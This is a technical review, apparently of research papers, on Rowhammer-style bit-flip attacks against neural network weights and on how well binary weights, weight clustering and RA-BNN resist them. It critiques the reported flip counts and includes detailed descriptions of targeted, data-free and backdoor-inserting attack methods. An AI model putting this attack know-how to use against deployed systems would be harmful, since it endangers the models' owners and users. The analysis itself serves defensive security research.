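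On VGG-11, binary weights did far better still. The 8-bit network had 90.01% accuracy and failed after 16.4 flips, while the binary one had 88% accuracy and failed after 7,874. Clustering with a coefficient of 0.0005, which the dissertation recommends for this network, raised the 8-bit count to only 29.8. Clustering was also less reliable than on ResNet-20. With 6-bit weights, the same coefficient lowered the count from 20.6 to 11.4, making the network easier to attack. The best clustered VGG-11 had 4-bit weights, took 82.6 flips on average and had 86.94% accuracy, so the binary network was better on both measures.

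Using fewer bits without clustering also helped in these experiments. Going from 8 to 4 bits raised the bit-flip count from 28 to 40.8 on ResNet-20 and from 16.4 to 49.3 on VGG-11, although Rakin and colleagues had found no clear pattern of this kind in 2019. The gain from 8 bits to 4 is small compared with the gain from 4 bits to 1.

The group also tested pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. They trained ResNet-20 with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most of them close to zero, and assumed that an attacker couldn't touch the removed ones. The network failed after only 6.8 flips. According to the dissertation, each remaining weight matters more, so changing one does more damage. Having fewer bits to attack therefore doesn't protect a network on its own, although the previous section described it as one advantage of binary networks.

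### The baseline behind the ratios

Ratios such as 19.3 and 480.1 depend on the 8-bit network as much as on the binary one, and the dissertation has a second set of 8-bit results. When the group rounded the weights only after training, ResNet-20 failed after an average of 11.2 flips instead of 28, and VGG-11 after 56.6 instead of 16.4. Against these networks, binary weights would be 48 times better on ResNet-20 and 139 times better on VGG-11. It is reasonable to compare networks that both had their weights restricted during training, since a binary network has to be trained that way. But the improvement on VGG-11 is about 25 times the improvement on ResNet-20 in the published ratios, and only about 3 times when the 8-bit weights are rounded after training.

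With quantization-aware training, VGG-11 was easier to break than ResNet-20, even though it has nearly 40 times as many weight bits. The dissertation concludes that larger networks resist BFA better, but it bases this on the networks rounded after training.

The choice of images adds further uncertainty. Park and colleagues ran BFA 50 times on an 8-bit ResNet-20 with batches of 64 images, and it took 30.3 flips on average, with a standard deviation of 15.4. With that much variation, an average of five runs can easily be off by seven flips. Park and colleagues also stopped each run at 50 flips, and about a quarter of the runs across the networks they tested had not succeeded by then, so the true averages are probably higher.

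### Why did a later comparison find 89 flips?

The later paper, *RA-BNN*, shares several authors with the 2020 defense papers. Its 2021 version compares defenses using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and its figures for the two 2020 methods differ from those originally reported.

| Weights | Clean accuracy (He) | Flips (He) | Clean accuracy (*RA-BNN*) | Flips (*RA-BNN*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 91.84% | 28.0 | 91.71% | 20 |
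| 8-bit, clustered | 90.02% | 58.8 | 90.02% | 42 |
| Binary | 88.36% | 541.2 | 89.01% | 89 |

The 2021 version reports a 4- to 28-fold improvement for the earlier work. The lower figure fits its table, where 89 flips is 4.5 times 20, but neither figure matches the published 19.3 or 480.1. The 2025 version also gives 89 flips for binary weights but 28 for an 8-bit network, an improvement of only 3.2 times.

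The disagreement comes from the count for the binary network, which is six times lower in the later paper. The original five runs had a standard deviation of about 50 flips, so an unlucky batch of images can't account for a drop of 450. The baseline fell only from 28 to 20, well within the variation that Park and colleagues measured, and a lower baseline would have raised the ratio.

A stronger version of the attack could explain part of the difference. The flip counts for the 8-bit and clustered networks are both lower by a factor of 1.4 in the later paper, so clustering is 2.1 times better than the baseline in both papers. If the later attack were 1.4 times as efficient on every network, the binary one would have failed after about 390 flips. That would still leave a factor of more than four that applies only to binary weights.

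The networks themselves may have differed. In the 2020 experiments the first layer was binary, as the dissertation's plots of its weights show. *RA-BNN* stresses that its design binarizes the first and last layers, unlike most earlier binary networks. If the binary-weight network in its comparison kept those layers at higher precision, BFA could have made large weight changes near the input, the kind it tends to select. That network's higher clean accuracy, 89.01% instead of 88.36%, would fit this explanation but could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

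The two papers may also have counted flips differently. BFA can flip the same bit twice, which restores it, so the number of flips can be larger than the number of bits changed in the end. The dissertation reports both numbers for its earlier attacks on 4- to 8-bit networks, and they differ in only one run out of 60, but those attacks took at most 50 flips. Repeats may be more common in an attack that takes hundreds of flips on single-bit weights. The 2020 abstract reports "effective" flips but doesn't define the word.

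A difference in the stopping rule would not explain the drop. The later attack stopped when the binary network's accuracy reached 10.99%, just under the 11% limit of 2020, and a stricter limit would only have raised the count. The published figures are not enough to tell which of the other causes is right; that would require running the same attack on both binary networks with the same images. Until then, the safest conclusion is that binary weights made BFA need between 3 and 19 times as many flips on ResNet-20, and that the 480-fold result for VGG-11 comes from a single set of experiments.

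### Binary weights compared with other defenses

The 2021 comparison includes two other ways to protect ResNet-20. The attack needed 49 flips against a network with 16 times as many weights. It needed 79 against weight reconstruction, which averages and clips groups of weights as the network runs so that one altered weight has less influence. Binary weights required the most flips, 89, though only slightly more than weight reconstruction. Binary weights also use an eighth of the memory of 8-bit weights, while the larger network uses 16 times as much.

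The result for the larger network is uncertain too. The 2025 version of *RA-BNN* reports that making every layer of an 8-bit ResNet-20 four times as wide, and the network about 16 times as large, raised the number of flips from 28 to 36. That is a factor of 1.3, compared with 2.5 in the other version. Doubling the width raised the count only to 30, a difference too small to distinguish from the effect of a different batch of images.

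### Could an attacker make that many flips?

The dissertation argues that requiring more flips makes a real attack much harder, partly because a longer Rowhammer attack gives the operating system more time to notice it, for example by checking the stored data for changes. The layout of memory is probably a bigger obstacle. A binary ResNet-20 occupies nine memory pages, so 541 flips would average about 60 per page, and 89 flips about ten. The memory that Tol and colleagues profiled averaged only about 12 weak cells per page, and they calculated that a page almost never has weak cells in even three required positions.

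Attackers don't need exactly the bits that BFA selects, as Yao and colleagues showed on 8-bit networks by searching only among the bits that their machine's memory could flip. If attackers did need those exact bits, they would therefore fail against either version of the binary network, and the dispute between 89 and 541 would make no practical difference. The counts for binary and clustered networks all come from simulations in which BFA could flip any bit, so they don't show how many flips the attack would need, or whether it would succeed at all, if it could flip only the weak cells of a real memory module.

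## Does binarizing activations and widening the network help?

The networks in the 2020 experiments had binary weights but ordinary activations, so each neuron could still pass on a number of any size. *RA-BNN*, which shares several authors with that work, made the activations binary too and widened the network to recover the lost accuracy. BFA needed far more flips against these networks, and the paper concludes that the design completely defends against it. That conclusion depends on a limit of 5,000 flips, which came from misreading an earlier Rowhammer experiment. A targeted attack also broke two of the paper's three CIFAR-10 networks within that limit.

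### Binary activations

The team's starting point was a comparison of three versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Flips to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.7% | 28 |
| Binary weights | 89.01% | 89 |
| Binary weights and activations | 82.33% | 1,080 |

The last row shows a complete binary network. Every layer has binary weights, including the first and last, and every activation is binary except the input image and the input to the last layer. Compared with binary weights alone, it took 12 times as many flips and lost almost seven percentage points of accuracy.

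Binary activations help because a neuron's output changes only when the sign of its sum changes. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) gives the minimum number of weight flips this takes. Each flip moves the sum by 2, so if the sum is T away from zero for a given input, reversing the output takes at least ⌊T/2⌋ + 1 flips. A neuron with a sum of 22 needs 12 flips among its own weights, all lowering the sum, before its output changes.

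Tolerant neurons don't guarantee a tolerant network, however. *MCEL* (2026), which proposes a way to train networks to withstand bit errors, reports that an earlier attempt to train every neuron for this tolerance failed. Flips change a prediction only if their effects reach the output layer and alter the winning class. Training for a wider margin at that layer worked better.

The attacks on complete binary networks fit this account. BFA placed most of its flips in the last two layers, whereas in networks with ordinary activations it had mainly targeted the first and last layers. According to the team, this is because the last layer still receives floating-point numbers, so errors there don't have to get past a sign function. Binarizing that input as well might stop BFA almost entirely, but the team considers such a network very hard to train.

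It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the activations. The factor of 12 on ResNet-20 compares 1,080 flips with 89 for binary weights, and the count of 89 is disputed. He and colleagues had reported 541 for binary weights, which would reduce the factor to about two.

A second version of *RA-BNN*, published as a conference paper in 2025, adds two more comparisons on CIFAR-10. A small VGG network failed after 34 flips with 8-bit weights, 48 with binary weights, and 1,969 with binary weights and activations. For ResNet-18 the counts were 17, 157 and 666. Compared with binary weights alone, adding binary activations multiplied the count by 41 on the VGG network and by about 4 on ResNet-18.

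The 48 flips are a problem for the older defense because binary weights alone made this VGG network only 1.4 times harder to break, whereas He and colleagues had found a 480-fold improvement on the larger VGG-11. The ResNet-20 counts may conflict because the later network kept its first and last layers in higher precision. That probably doesn't explain the difference between the VGG results, because the 2025 version lists the binary-weight networks at the same size as the complete binary ones.

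### Early Growth

82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is too low to be useful, and the usual remedy is to widen the network by giving each layer more channels. A complete binary network with three times as many channels in every layer came close to the accuracy of an 8-bit one. But a layer has a set of weights for every pair of input and output channels, so tripling the width makes the network nine times as large. The team's method, Early Growth (renamed RA-Growth in 2025), sets each layer's width separately during training.

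1. Start with a complete binary network of normal width and add spare output channels to each layer. Give every channel a mask, a real number m that training can adjust. The masks of the original channels start at 1 and those of the spare channels between -1 and -0.1.
2. At each training step, turn every mask into a switch that is either 1 or 0, using the Gumbel-Sigmoid function described below.
3. Multiply each channel's binary weights by its switch, so that a channel whose switch is 0 contributes nothing. A spare channel joins the network the first time its switch becomes 1.
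4. Adjust the weights and masks together to reduce the ordinary classification loss.
5. Stop growing once most layers have kept the same width for two iterations in a row. In the team's example, a VGG network, this happened after about 35 iterations.
6. Build a new network from the channels that are switched on, discard the masks, reset the weights and train again. In a ResNet, every layer within a block gets the width of the widest one, because the block adds its input to its output and the sizes have to match.

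Like the sign of a binary weight, the switch in step 2 has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-Sigmoid function replaces it with a smooth one:

p = σ((log σ(βm) + g₁ - g₂) / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)).

Here g₁ and g₂ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, β is a factor that changes on a schedule during growth, and T, the temperature, sets how close p usually comes to 0 or 1. The network computes its output with p rounded to 0 or 1, while training uses the gradient of the unrounded p. The random draws sometimes switch on a spare channel with a negative mask, which makes it possible to test during training whether the channel reduces the loss.

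Taken literally, the formula would switch a channel on at most half the time, because log σ(βm) is never above zero. The standard version uses βm instead of log σ(βm), and the team's code may too.

The training objective rewards neither resistance to attack nor a small network. Training picks the extra channels for accuracy, so any gain in robustness is a side effect. The team didn't attack a complete binary network widened by the same factor in every layer, so the experiments can't show whether choosing each layer's width separately makes a network more robust than widening every layer equally.

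### Results within 5,000 flips

The team ran each attack three times, stopping at 5,000 flips, and reported the best run. RA-BNN, the widened network, resisted the attacks best on the larger benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. These are the results for ResNet-18 against untargeted BFA.

| Dataset | Network | Weight bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Flips |
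|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | 90.6 million | 75.19% | 1.0% | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Complete binary | 11.3 million | 66.14% | 15.47% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | RA-BNN | 39.5 million | 72.29% | 54.22% | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | 8-bit | 93.6 million | 69.1% | 0.11% | 13 |
| ImageNet | Complete binary | 11.7 million | 51.9% | 4.33% | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | RA-BNN | 73.1 million | 60.9% | 37.1% | 5,000 |

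A network that survives 5,000 flips is far more robust than one that fails after 13. Still, RA-BNN lost 24 percentage points on ImageNet, more than a third of its accuracy, so few owners would call it a complete defense. The team counts a defense as successful if accuracy stays above random guessing, a standard the ordinary complete binary network also met, with 4.33% accuracy.

The 2025 version's summary of the ImageNet results overstates what the team tested. It gives RA-BNN's accuracy as 60.9% to 62.9% before the attack and 37.1% after it. The 62.9% belongs to a variant whose first and last layers are not binary, and the team reports no attack on that variant. The summary also gives 4.3% after the attack for a group of earlier binary networks, but the team attacked only one, which it had trained itself.

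The two versions differ on CIFAR-10, where the team also ran a targeted attack from *T-BFA* (2020) meant to make the network put every image in one class. In the table, a plain number is how many flips it took to make the network fail, and a percentage is the accuracy that remained after 5,000 flips.

| Network and attack | Complete binary (2021) | RA-BNN (2021) | Complete binary (2025) | RA-BNN (2025) |
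|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, untargeted | 1,080 | 2,519 | 1,080 | 1,150 |
| ResNet-20, targeted | 529 | 226 | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet-18, untargeted | 17.7% | 51.29% | 666 | 39.90% |
| ResNet-18, targeted | 1,545 | 3,983 | 493 | 4,230 |
| VGG, untargeted | 2,149 | 72.68% | 1,969 | 80.39% |
| VGG, targeted | 2,157 | 78.99% | 3,956 | 70.47% |

### The targeted attack on ResNet-20

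The targeted attack broke the widened ResNet-20 with 226 flips, fewer than half the 529 it needed for the ordinary complete binary network. The team notes that targeted attacks work better against RA-BNN but compares the 226 flips only with the 6 that broke the 8-bit network, a 38-fold improvement. It doesn't discuss why the wider network did worse than the narrower one. Each attack was run only three times, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

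An attacker who only wants to ruin the network can also use the targeted search, because a network that puts every CIFAR-10 image in the same class has 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. The widened ResNet-20 therefore fails after at most 226 flips, not the 2,519 needed by the untargeted search. *T-BFA* had already reported that such an attack needs about one-seventh as many flips as BFA to reduce accuracy to 10%.

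The 2021 version of the paper describes its defense as unbroken on ResNet-18 because accuracy was still 51.29% after 5,000 untargeted bit flips. But the targeted attack reduced the same network to random guessing with 3,983 flips. Only the widened VGG network withstood both attacks, and the team reports no targeted attacks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

In the 2021 results, widening the network more than doubled the number of flips needed on ResNet-18 and VGG but cut it by more than half on ResNet-20, taking the lower count from the two attacks in each case.

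### What changed in 2025

The 2025 version still claims to defeat BFA completely, but several of the supporting numbers have changed. The widened ResNet-20 has the same clean accuracy, 90.18%, and is still about seven times the size of the ordinary one, but it now fails after 1,150 flips instead of 2,519. That is only 6% more than the ordinary network's 1,080. On these figures, widening recovered eight points of accuracy and added almost no robustness. The 2025 version omits the targeted attacks on ResNet-20, including the one that needed only 226 flips.

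The ResNet-18 results changed even more. In 2021, the complete binary version still had 17.7% accuracy after 5,000 untargeted flips, but in 2025 it failed after 666. The new RA-BNN has 36% more weight bits than the old one but lower accuracy after the attack (39.90%, down from 51.29%). The clean accuracies of both networks also changed slightly, so the team probably retrained them. The number of flips needed to break a complete binary network can evidently vary by a factor of seven or more between sets of experiments, a larger difference than many of the improvements the two versions report.

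The headline improvement also changed, from more than 125 times in 2021 to "up to 100×" in 2025. The 2021 figure compares RA-BNN with an 8-bit ResNet-20 that failed after 20 flips. With the 28 flips from the team's opening comparison, the improvement would be 90 times. The 2025 figure compares the widened VGG network with the binary-weight one that failed after 48 flips. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results are the same in both versions.

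### Would 5,000 flips take seven months?

Both versions justify the 5,000-flip limit with the same calculation. They cite a Rowhammer attack that took about 95 hours to flip 91 bits, a rate at which 5,000 flips would take about seven months. The team calls this "practically impossible" and concludes that a network that survives 5,000 flips is safe from BFA.

The figures come from *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017), which describes an attack that gains administrator rights on an ordinary Linux computer. The attackers needed to flip any one of 29 bits in the program that checks passwords. They spent 26.1 hours searching memory and found 91 places where one of those bits could flip, then waited 69.4 hours for the operating system to load the program into one of them. The 95 hours are therefore the duration of one complete attack that needed one useful flip, not a rate at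 which Rowhammer flips bits.

The attack was also slow because the attackers chose to hide it. They ran their code in SGX, a protected area of Intel processors that other software can't inspect, and moved the program around in memory in a way that was hard to detect. SGX hid the attack in the original experiment, but *RA-BNN* describes SGX as a protection that the attack had to overcome.

In the same 2017 work, the actual flip rate depended heavily on the machine. An eight-hour test on a desktop flipped bits at 25,223 different positions within a memory page, so 5,000 flips would take at most about an hour and a half. A server with the same type of memory had three flips in eight hours, and at that rate 5,000 would take about a year and a half.

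Attackers can flip bits even faster on newer desktops. *ρHammer* (2025) reports average rates from 995 to 187,000 flips per minute on four generations of Intel processors with DDR4 memory. At those rates, 5,000 flips take between about two seconds and five minutes. However, one of the seven memory modules produced no flips on any of the processors, and a firmware setting prevented almost all flips on the two newest processors. The researchers also found no working method for DDR5 memory.

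None of these rates applies to BFA, because they include flips anywhere in memory and BFA needs to flip particular bits. Abumandour and colleagues consider an attacker who has searched one gigabyte of memory with very few weak cells, 0.01 per million bits. The chance that the attacker can flip one exact bit is 0.26%, but it rises to at least 94.8% if any bit in a small group of the paper's chosen targets will do.

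Memory layout is therefore a better argument for RA-BNN than the seven months are. One page holds 32,768 binary weights, so the widened ResNet-20 fills 60 pages and the widened ImageNet network fills 2,231. If an attacker can flip only one chosen bit per page, as Tol and colleagues assumed, those page counts are also the most bits they can flip. Both limits are well below what the attacks needed. The targeted attack on the ResNet-20 took 226 flips, and the ImageNet network still had 37.1% accuracy after 5,000.

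This argument favors the ordinary complete binary ResNet-20 even more, because it fills only nine pages and took 529 targeted flips to break. Widening a network gives the attacker more pages to use, which partly offsets any increase in the number of flips. As with the earlier defenses, the argument holds only for an attacker who needs to flip the exact bits that the search picked.

### Did BFA search these networks properly?

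A network that survives BFA may be robust, or BFA may be bad at finding its weak points. BFA relies on gradients, and the sign function in a binary activation blocks them. During training, the team replaced the sign function with a smooth curve that starts almost straight and gradually sharpens into a step. By the end of training, the curve's slope is zero for any input more than about 0.14 from the step.

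If the attack used this final curve, most neurons would block the gradient, and BFA would have little information about which weights matter in the earlier layers. The team doesn't report which slope the attack used. BFA placed most of its flips in the last two layers, where no binary activation lies between the weights and the output. The team reads this as a sign that the network is most vulnerable there, but it could also mean that BFA had clear gradient information only in those layers. Repeating the search with a smoother slope would help to separate the two explanations.

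BFA also evaluates flips one at a time. If reversing a neuron takes 12 flips, the first 11 may have almost no effect on the loss, so the search could miss a damaging combination. Averaging over many images reduces this problem, since the neuron's sum will be close to zero for some of them.

Attacks on binary networks through their inputs have run into similar difficulties. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* says gradient-based attacks are challenging because the networks are discrete and non-differentiable, and instead treats the attack as an integer optimization problem. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of attack, cites earlier work on vanishing gradients in fully binary networks.

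The 5,000-flip results are therefore lower bounds for two search methods, applied only to the binary weights. They don't cover better searches or attacks on the values that a binary network keeps in higher precision. Kundu and colleagues later made a binary network misclassify up to 68.1% of test images with as few as 150 flips among its 10.3 million weights.

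## Do the defenses hold against attackers with other goals or constraints?

BFA assumes an attacker who wants to ruin the whole network, has real images, and can flip any bit in memory. Most of the flip counts for clustered and binary networks rest on those assumptions. Attackers who target one class need far fewer flips against either defense, and attackers without any images do at least as well as BFA. An attacker who can flip only one bit per memory page does much worse, but mainly against small networks.

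### Aiming for a chosen class

BFA looks for flips that raise the loss, so any wrong answer counts as progress. The 2020 attack in *T-BFA* keeps the same bit-by-bit search but lowers the usual classification loss L, measured between the network's output f(x) for image x and a class q that the attacker has picked. The attack has three versions.

1. All-to-one lowers the average of L(f(x), q) over images of every class, until the network puts everything in class q.
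2. One-to-one lowers the same average over images of a single source class p and ignores what happens to the rest.
3. Stealthy one-to-one adds L(f(x), t) for images of the other classes, where t is the correct class, so flips that disturb those images count against the attacker.

The one-to-one versions need images of the source class. On CIFAR-10, the team used 500 of that class's 1,000 test images for the search and measured success on the other 500. The table gives the average number of flips for ResNet-20, with the two defenses that He and colleagues proposed earlier that year.

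| | 8-bit | 8-bit, clustered | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.9% | 91.29% | 88.24% |
| All-to-one | 5.2 flips | 5.6 flips | 35.5 flips |
| One-to-one | 4.4 flips | 3.0 flips | 17 flips |
| Stealthy one-to-one | 3.6 flips | 8.6 flips | 16 flips |

Every attack succeeded on more than 97% of the chosen images. The paper reports that clustering makes the attacker flip about 2 times as many bits and binary weights about 5 times as many, but this is true only of the stealthy attack. Clustering added less than half a flip to the all-to-one attack, and the one-to-one attack took fewer flips on the clustered network than on the ordinary one. The clustered network's clean accuracy exactly matches what He reported for a coefficient of 0.0005, so its clustering penalty was probably weaker than the 0.001 that worked best against BFA. An owner who tests the network would notice even the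 stealthy attack, because it lowered accuracy on the other classes to about 66% in both 8-bit networks and 73% in the binary one.

Binary weights kept their relative advantage under the all-to-one attack, which took 6.8 times as many flips on the binary network as on the 8-bit one. This is within the range of 3 to 19 times measured with BFA. But an all-to-one attack also meets BFA's standard for failure, so the binary ResNet-20 fails after about 36 flips rather than the 89 or 541 reported for BFA. The complete binary ResNet-20, which also has binary activations, took 529 flips under an attack of the same kind, about 15 times as many. These are separate experiments, but they suggest that binary activations protect against this attack more than binary weights do.

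The location of the flips helps explain the low counts. In ResNet-20 and VGG-11, more than 90% of the all-to-one flips and all of the stealthy ones were in the last layer, which combines the network's features into one score per class. In ResNet-20, this layer has 64 weights per class. They multiply features that come out of a ReLU and so are never negative, which means that raising a weight can only raise the score of its class, for any image.

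If the last layer is binary with a single scaling factor, a class whose 64 weights are all positive scores at least as high as any other class on every image, ignoring the small constant the network may add to each score. About half of the 64 weights normally start out negative, so roughly 32 flips would be enough, and the attacker could choose them without images or a search. The measured 35.5 flips is close to this, although the paper doesn't report which layers the flips in the binary network hit.

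Protecting the last layer would not stop the attack, because all three versions still succeeded without changing it, using fewer than 30 additional bit flips.

### A test that amounts to ternary weights

The same paper attacks ResNet-20 at four bit widths, always with class 0 as the source and class 9 as the target. The 2-bit version is effectively a ternary network if the team used the rounding rule the paper describes. With 2 bits, the step between values equals the largest absolute weight in the layer, so every weight rounds to -1, 0 or +1 steps. The fourth bit pattern represents -2 steps, which a bit flip can produce but rounding normally doesn't.

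| Weights | Clean accuracy | All-to-one | One-to-one | Stealthy one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 92.91% | 6.0 flips | 2.2 flips | 4.4 flips |
| 6-bit | 92.41% | 6.2 flips | 2 flips | 1.6 flips |
| 4-bit | 91.33% | 4.4 flips | 4 flips | 16.4 flips |
| 2-bit | 90.3% | 37.6 flips | 17.6 flips | 19.6 flips |

Going from 8 bits to 4 did not help against the all-to-one attack, but going from 4 to 2 multiplied the number of bit flips needed by more than eight. The 2-bit network was about as hard to attack as the binary one in the earlier table and two percentage points more accurate. This result favors ternary weights, but it comes from one small network and one pair of classes. The paper describes the attacks on low bit widths as only slightly weaker.

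### Choosing all the bits together

BFA and its targeted versions pick bits one at a time, without revisiting earlier choices. *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of bits as a single optimization problem. Its attack, TA-LBF, makes the network assign one specific image to a chosen class without changing the image, while trying to keep all other predictions the same.

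The attack changes only the last-layer weights that feed the scores of the image's true class and the target class. In an 8-bit ResNet-20 these are 128 weights, or 1,024 bits. The attack treats each bit as an unknown that can be 0 or 1 and minimizes a sum of two losses while changing at most k bits. The first loss is zero once the target class scores clearly above, and the true class clearly below, the highest pre-attack score of any class other than the true one. The second is the ordinary classification loss on a small set of other images (128 for CIFAR-10, 512 for ImageNet).

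Problems with 0-or-1 unknowns are hard to solve directly, so Bai and colleagues replace the 0-or-1 condition with two smooth ones. Each unknown may take any value between 0 and 1, and together the unknowns must lie on a sphere that passes through every all-0-or-1 combination. With two bits, the first condition gives a square and the second a circle through its corners, so they meet only where both bits are 0 or 1. The algorithm alternates between satisfying the conditions and lowering the losses until the two steps agree. If the attack fails, the algorithm gives less weight to the other images, and after eight failures it doubles k.

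The TA-LBF attack succeeded on all 1,000 test cases against an undefended 8-bit ResNet-20, with an average of 5.57 bit flips. Weight clustering with a coefficient of 0.001 raised the average to 18.93 flips and lowered clean accuracy from 92.16% to 91.01%. The attack still succeeded every time, and the attacked network kept 87.3% accuracy on other images. Bai and colleagues also varied the clustering strength and ran an older backdoor attack, TBT, on the same networks.

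| Clustering coefficient | Clean accuracy | TA-LBF, flips (100% success) | TBT, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.16% | 5.57 | 97.3% |
| 0.0005 | 91.42% | 13.47 | 66.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.01% | 18.93 | 52.3% |
| 0.005 | 88.03% | 25.52 | 12.7% |
| 0.01 | 85.65% | 24.60 | 10.1% |

At the usual setting, clustering increased the number of flips TA-LBF needed by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.1 for BFA. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy a lot and added little protection. On ImageNet, clustering raised the number of flips needed for ResNet-18 from 7.37 to 51.11, but clean accuracy fell from 69.50% to 63.62%, a loss few owners would accept for that much protection.

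The same experiments are a reason to treat all these counts with caution. When Bai and colleagues ran the stealthy one-to-one attack on a ResNet-20 clustered with a coefficient of 0.0005, it took about 31 flips, compared with 8.6 in *T-BFA*. The two teams judged success differently and attacked different pairs of classes, and their counts for the undefended network also differ, by a factor of 2.8. Bai and colleagues did not test TA-LBF on binary weights.

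### Backdoors

TBT (Targeted Bit Trojan), from 2020, first designs a trigger, a small patch for the corner of an image, and then flips bits in the last layer to install the backdoor. In the table above, clustering looks like a strong defense against TBT. With a coefficient of 0.001, the backdoor worked only 52.3% of the time, and with 0.01 its success rate was no better than chance.

This is partly because TBT didn't make up for the defense by flipping more bits. It flipped between 237 and 254 bits in all five networks, whether or not the backdoor worked. TA-LBF raises its flip limit when it fails, so clustering leads to a higher flip count instead of a lower success rate.

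Clustering resisted one backdoor attack but not another. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, the 2022 extension of TA-LBF, presents an attack that jointly chooses the trigger and the bits to flip. The attack needed 4.5 flips for a 96.06% success rate on the undefended ResNet-20, and 9.9 flips for 92.08% on the clustered network, where accuracy on ordinary images was 87.46%. TBT, rerun with different settings, reached only 41.27% on the clustered network with 124.8 flips, and its result varied widely with the target class.

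On ImageNet, the clustered ResNet-18 was harder to attack, with the new attack needing 63.6 flips, up from 3.4. The attack still succeeded almost completely, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 63.62% to 56.83%. TBT reduced the network's accuracy to 0.10%, so it destroyed the classifier instead of hiding a backdoor in it.

The very low flip counts also depend on the size of the trigger. The standard trigger was a square of 10 by 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. With a 6 by 6 trigger, the attack on the undefended network needed 14.9 flips and cut accuracy on ordinary images to 52%. With a 16 by 16 trigger, it needed only 0.1 flips on average. The patch alone nearly always fooled the network, so restricting weight values can't be expected to stop an attack with a trigger that large.

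### An attacker without data

An attacker who has the weights may still lack suitable images, for example if the network reads private medical scans. ZeBRA, the 2021 attack by Park and colleagues, makes its own. It relies on batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network and store the mean and standard deviation that each channel had during training. ZeBRA starts from random noise with random labels and adjusts the noise to reduce

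0.2 × classification loss + 0.1 × statistics loss,

where the statistics loss adds up the squared differences between the stored means and standard deviations and those that the noise produces. The resulting images look nothing like photographs, but the network responds to them much as it does to real ones. ZeBRA uses 64 of them to run BFA's ordinary search, and if the attack needs too many flips, it makes a new set and tries again.

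Park and colleagues tested ZeBRA and BFA on ResNet-20 with clustering at 8, 6 and 4 bits and clustering coefficients up to 0.001. ZeBRA needed 22.4 flips on average to reduce the network to random guessing, and BFA with real images needed 38.7. Without clustering, ZeBRA needed between 10 and 14 flips at the same bit widths, so clustering roughly doubled the number of flips, much as it does for BFA.

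ZeBRA's invented images work better on average than BFA's real ones, mostly because some batches of real images are poor. In 50 runs on the undefended 8-bit ResNet-20, BFA needed nearly three times as many flips as ZeBRA on average, but the best run of each caused failure in 8 flips. An attacker with a copy of the weights can test many batches offline and carry out only the best attack, so the average over five batches that He et al. reported for clustered networks overstates the number of flips such an attacker needs. This matters less for the binary ResNet-20, whose five runs varied by only about 50 flips around the average of 541.

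In its main experiments, ZeBRA used real validation images to decide when the network had failed. When it used synthetic images for this step too, the undefended ResNet-20's accuracy fell to 11.3% on average after 8.5 flips, slightly short of complete failure. Park and colleagues did not try ZeBRA on binary networks. These usually have batch normalization, so it should be possible to make synthetic images for them, but it is unknown whether those images would guide the search as effectively.

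### One flip per memory page

All the counts above come from simulations in which any bit can flip. Tol and colleagues planned their 2021 Rowhammer backdoor around one flip per memory page, so the number of pages a network fills limits the number of flips. In their tests, a binary ResNet-32 filled only 65 pages, too few for the backdoor to work, but clustering did not protect the network.

The limit of 65 comes from the size of the stored network, not from the values of its weights. Clustering changes the values but still uses eight bits per weight, so the number of pages stays the same. Storing each binary weight in a whole byte, as some software does for convenience, would leave the network's values unchanged and raise the limit to 520. (The usual ResNet-32 has about 460,000 weights and would fill only 15 pages at one bit each, so the network in this test was probably wider, or kept some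 weights in more bits.)

Small size alone is not enough. An 8-bit ResNet-20 fills 66 pages, almost the same number as the binary network, and the same team put a backdoor into it with ten flips. The binary network was safe because it both had few pages and had weights hard enough to exploit that the backdoor needed more flips than there were pages.

The rule also undermines some of the targeted attacks described above. TA-LBF makes all its changes to a ResNet-20 within 128 bytes, which lie on one page or at most a few. The stealthy one-to-one attack stays within the 640 bytes of the last layer. Under the rule, neither could make more than a few flips, although an attacker who repeated the search with the rule as a constraint might find other bits to flip. The binary ResNet-20 fills nine pages, and the targeted attack that needed the fewest flips on it still took 16.

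One flip per page is a cautious planning rule, not a physical limit. *T-BFA* also used Rowhammer on a real machine with older DDR3 memory, flipping 11 bits in an undefended 8-bit MobileNet-V2, two of them on the same page. The attack made the model classify 96.8% of hen images as geese. Its search first chose bits without regard to which ones the memory could flip. If some of them would not flip, the attack ruled out that set and searched for a new one.

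An attacker who is flexible in this way could also do better against a binary network. Suppose that one bit in a hundred on a page would help the attacker, and that half of the weak cells flip in the right direction. With about 12 weak cells per page, spread at random over the 128 megabytes that Tol and colleagues profiled, around 50 physical pages would have two useful flips for a given page of weights, and about one would have three. The attacker could then make 18 flips or a few more in a nine-page network, which is enough for the one-to-one attacks in the table but not for the all-to-one attack. The other weak cells on those pages might flip too, but a few random flips usually do little harm.

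The limit on flips per page stops mattering for larger binary networks. A binary ResNet-18 for ImageNet fills about 360 pages, and a language model with two billion binary weights would fill about 61,000. Even at one flip per page, an attacker could make far more flips than any targeted attack on a binary ResNet-20 needed. The safety of a large binary model therefore depends on how many flips an attack on it requires. The experiments with targeted attacks measured that number only on small CIFAR-10 networks, where binary weights raised it by a factor of about four to seven.

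## Can an attack be designed for binary weights?

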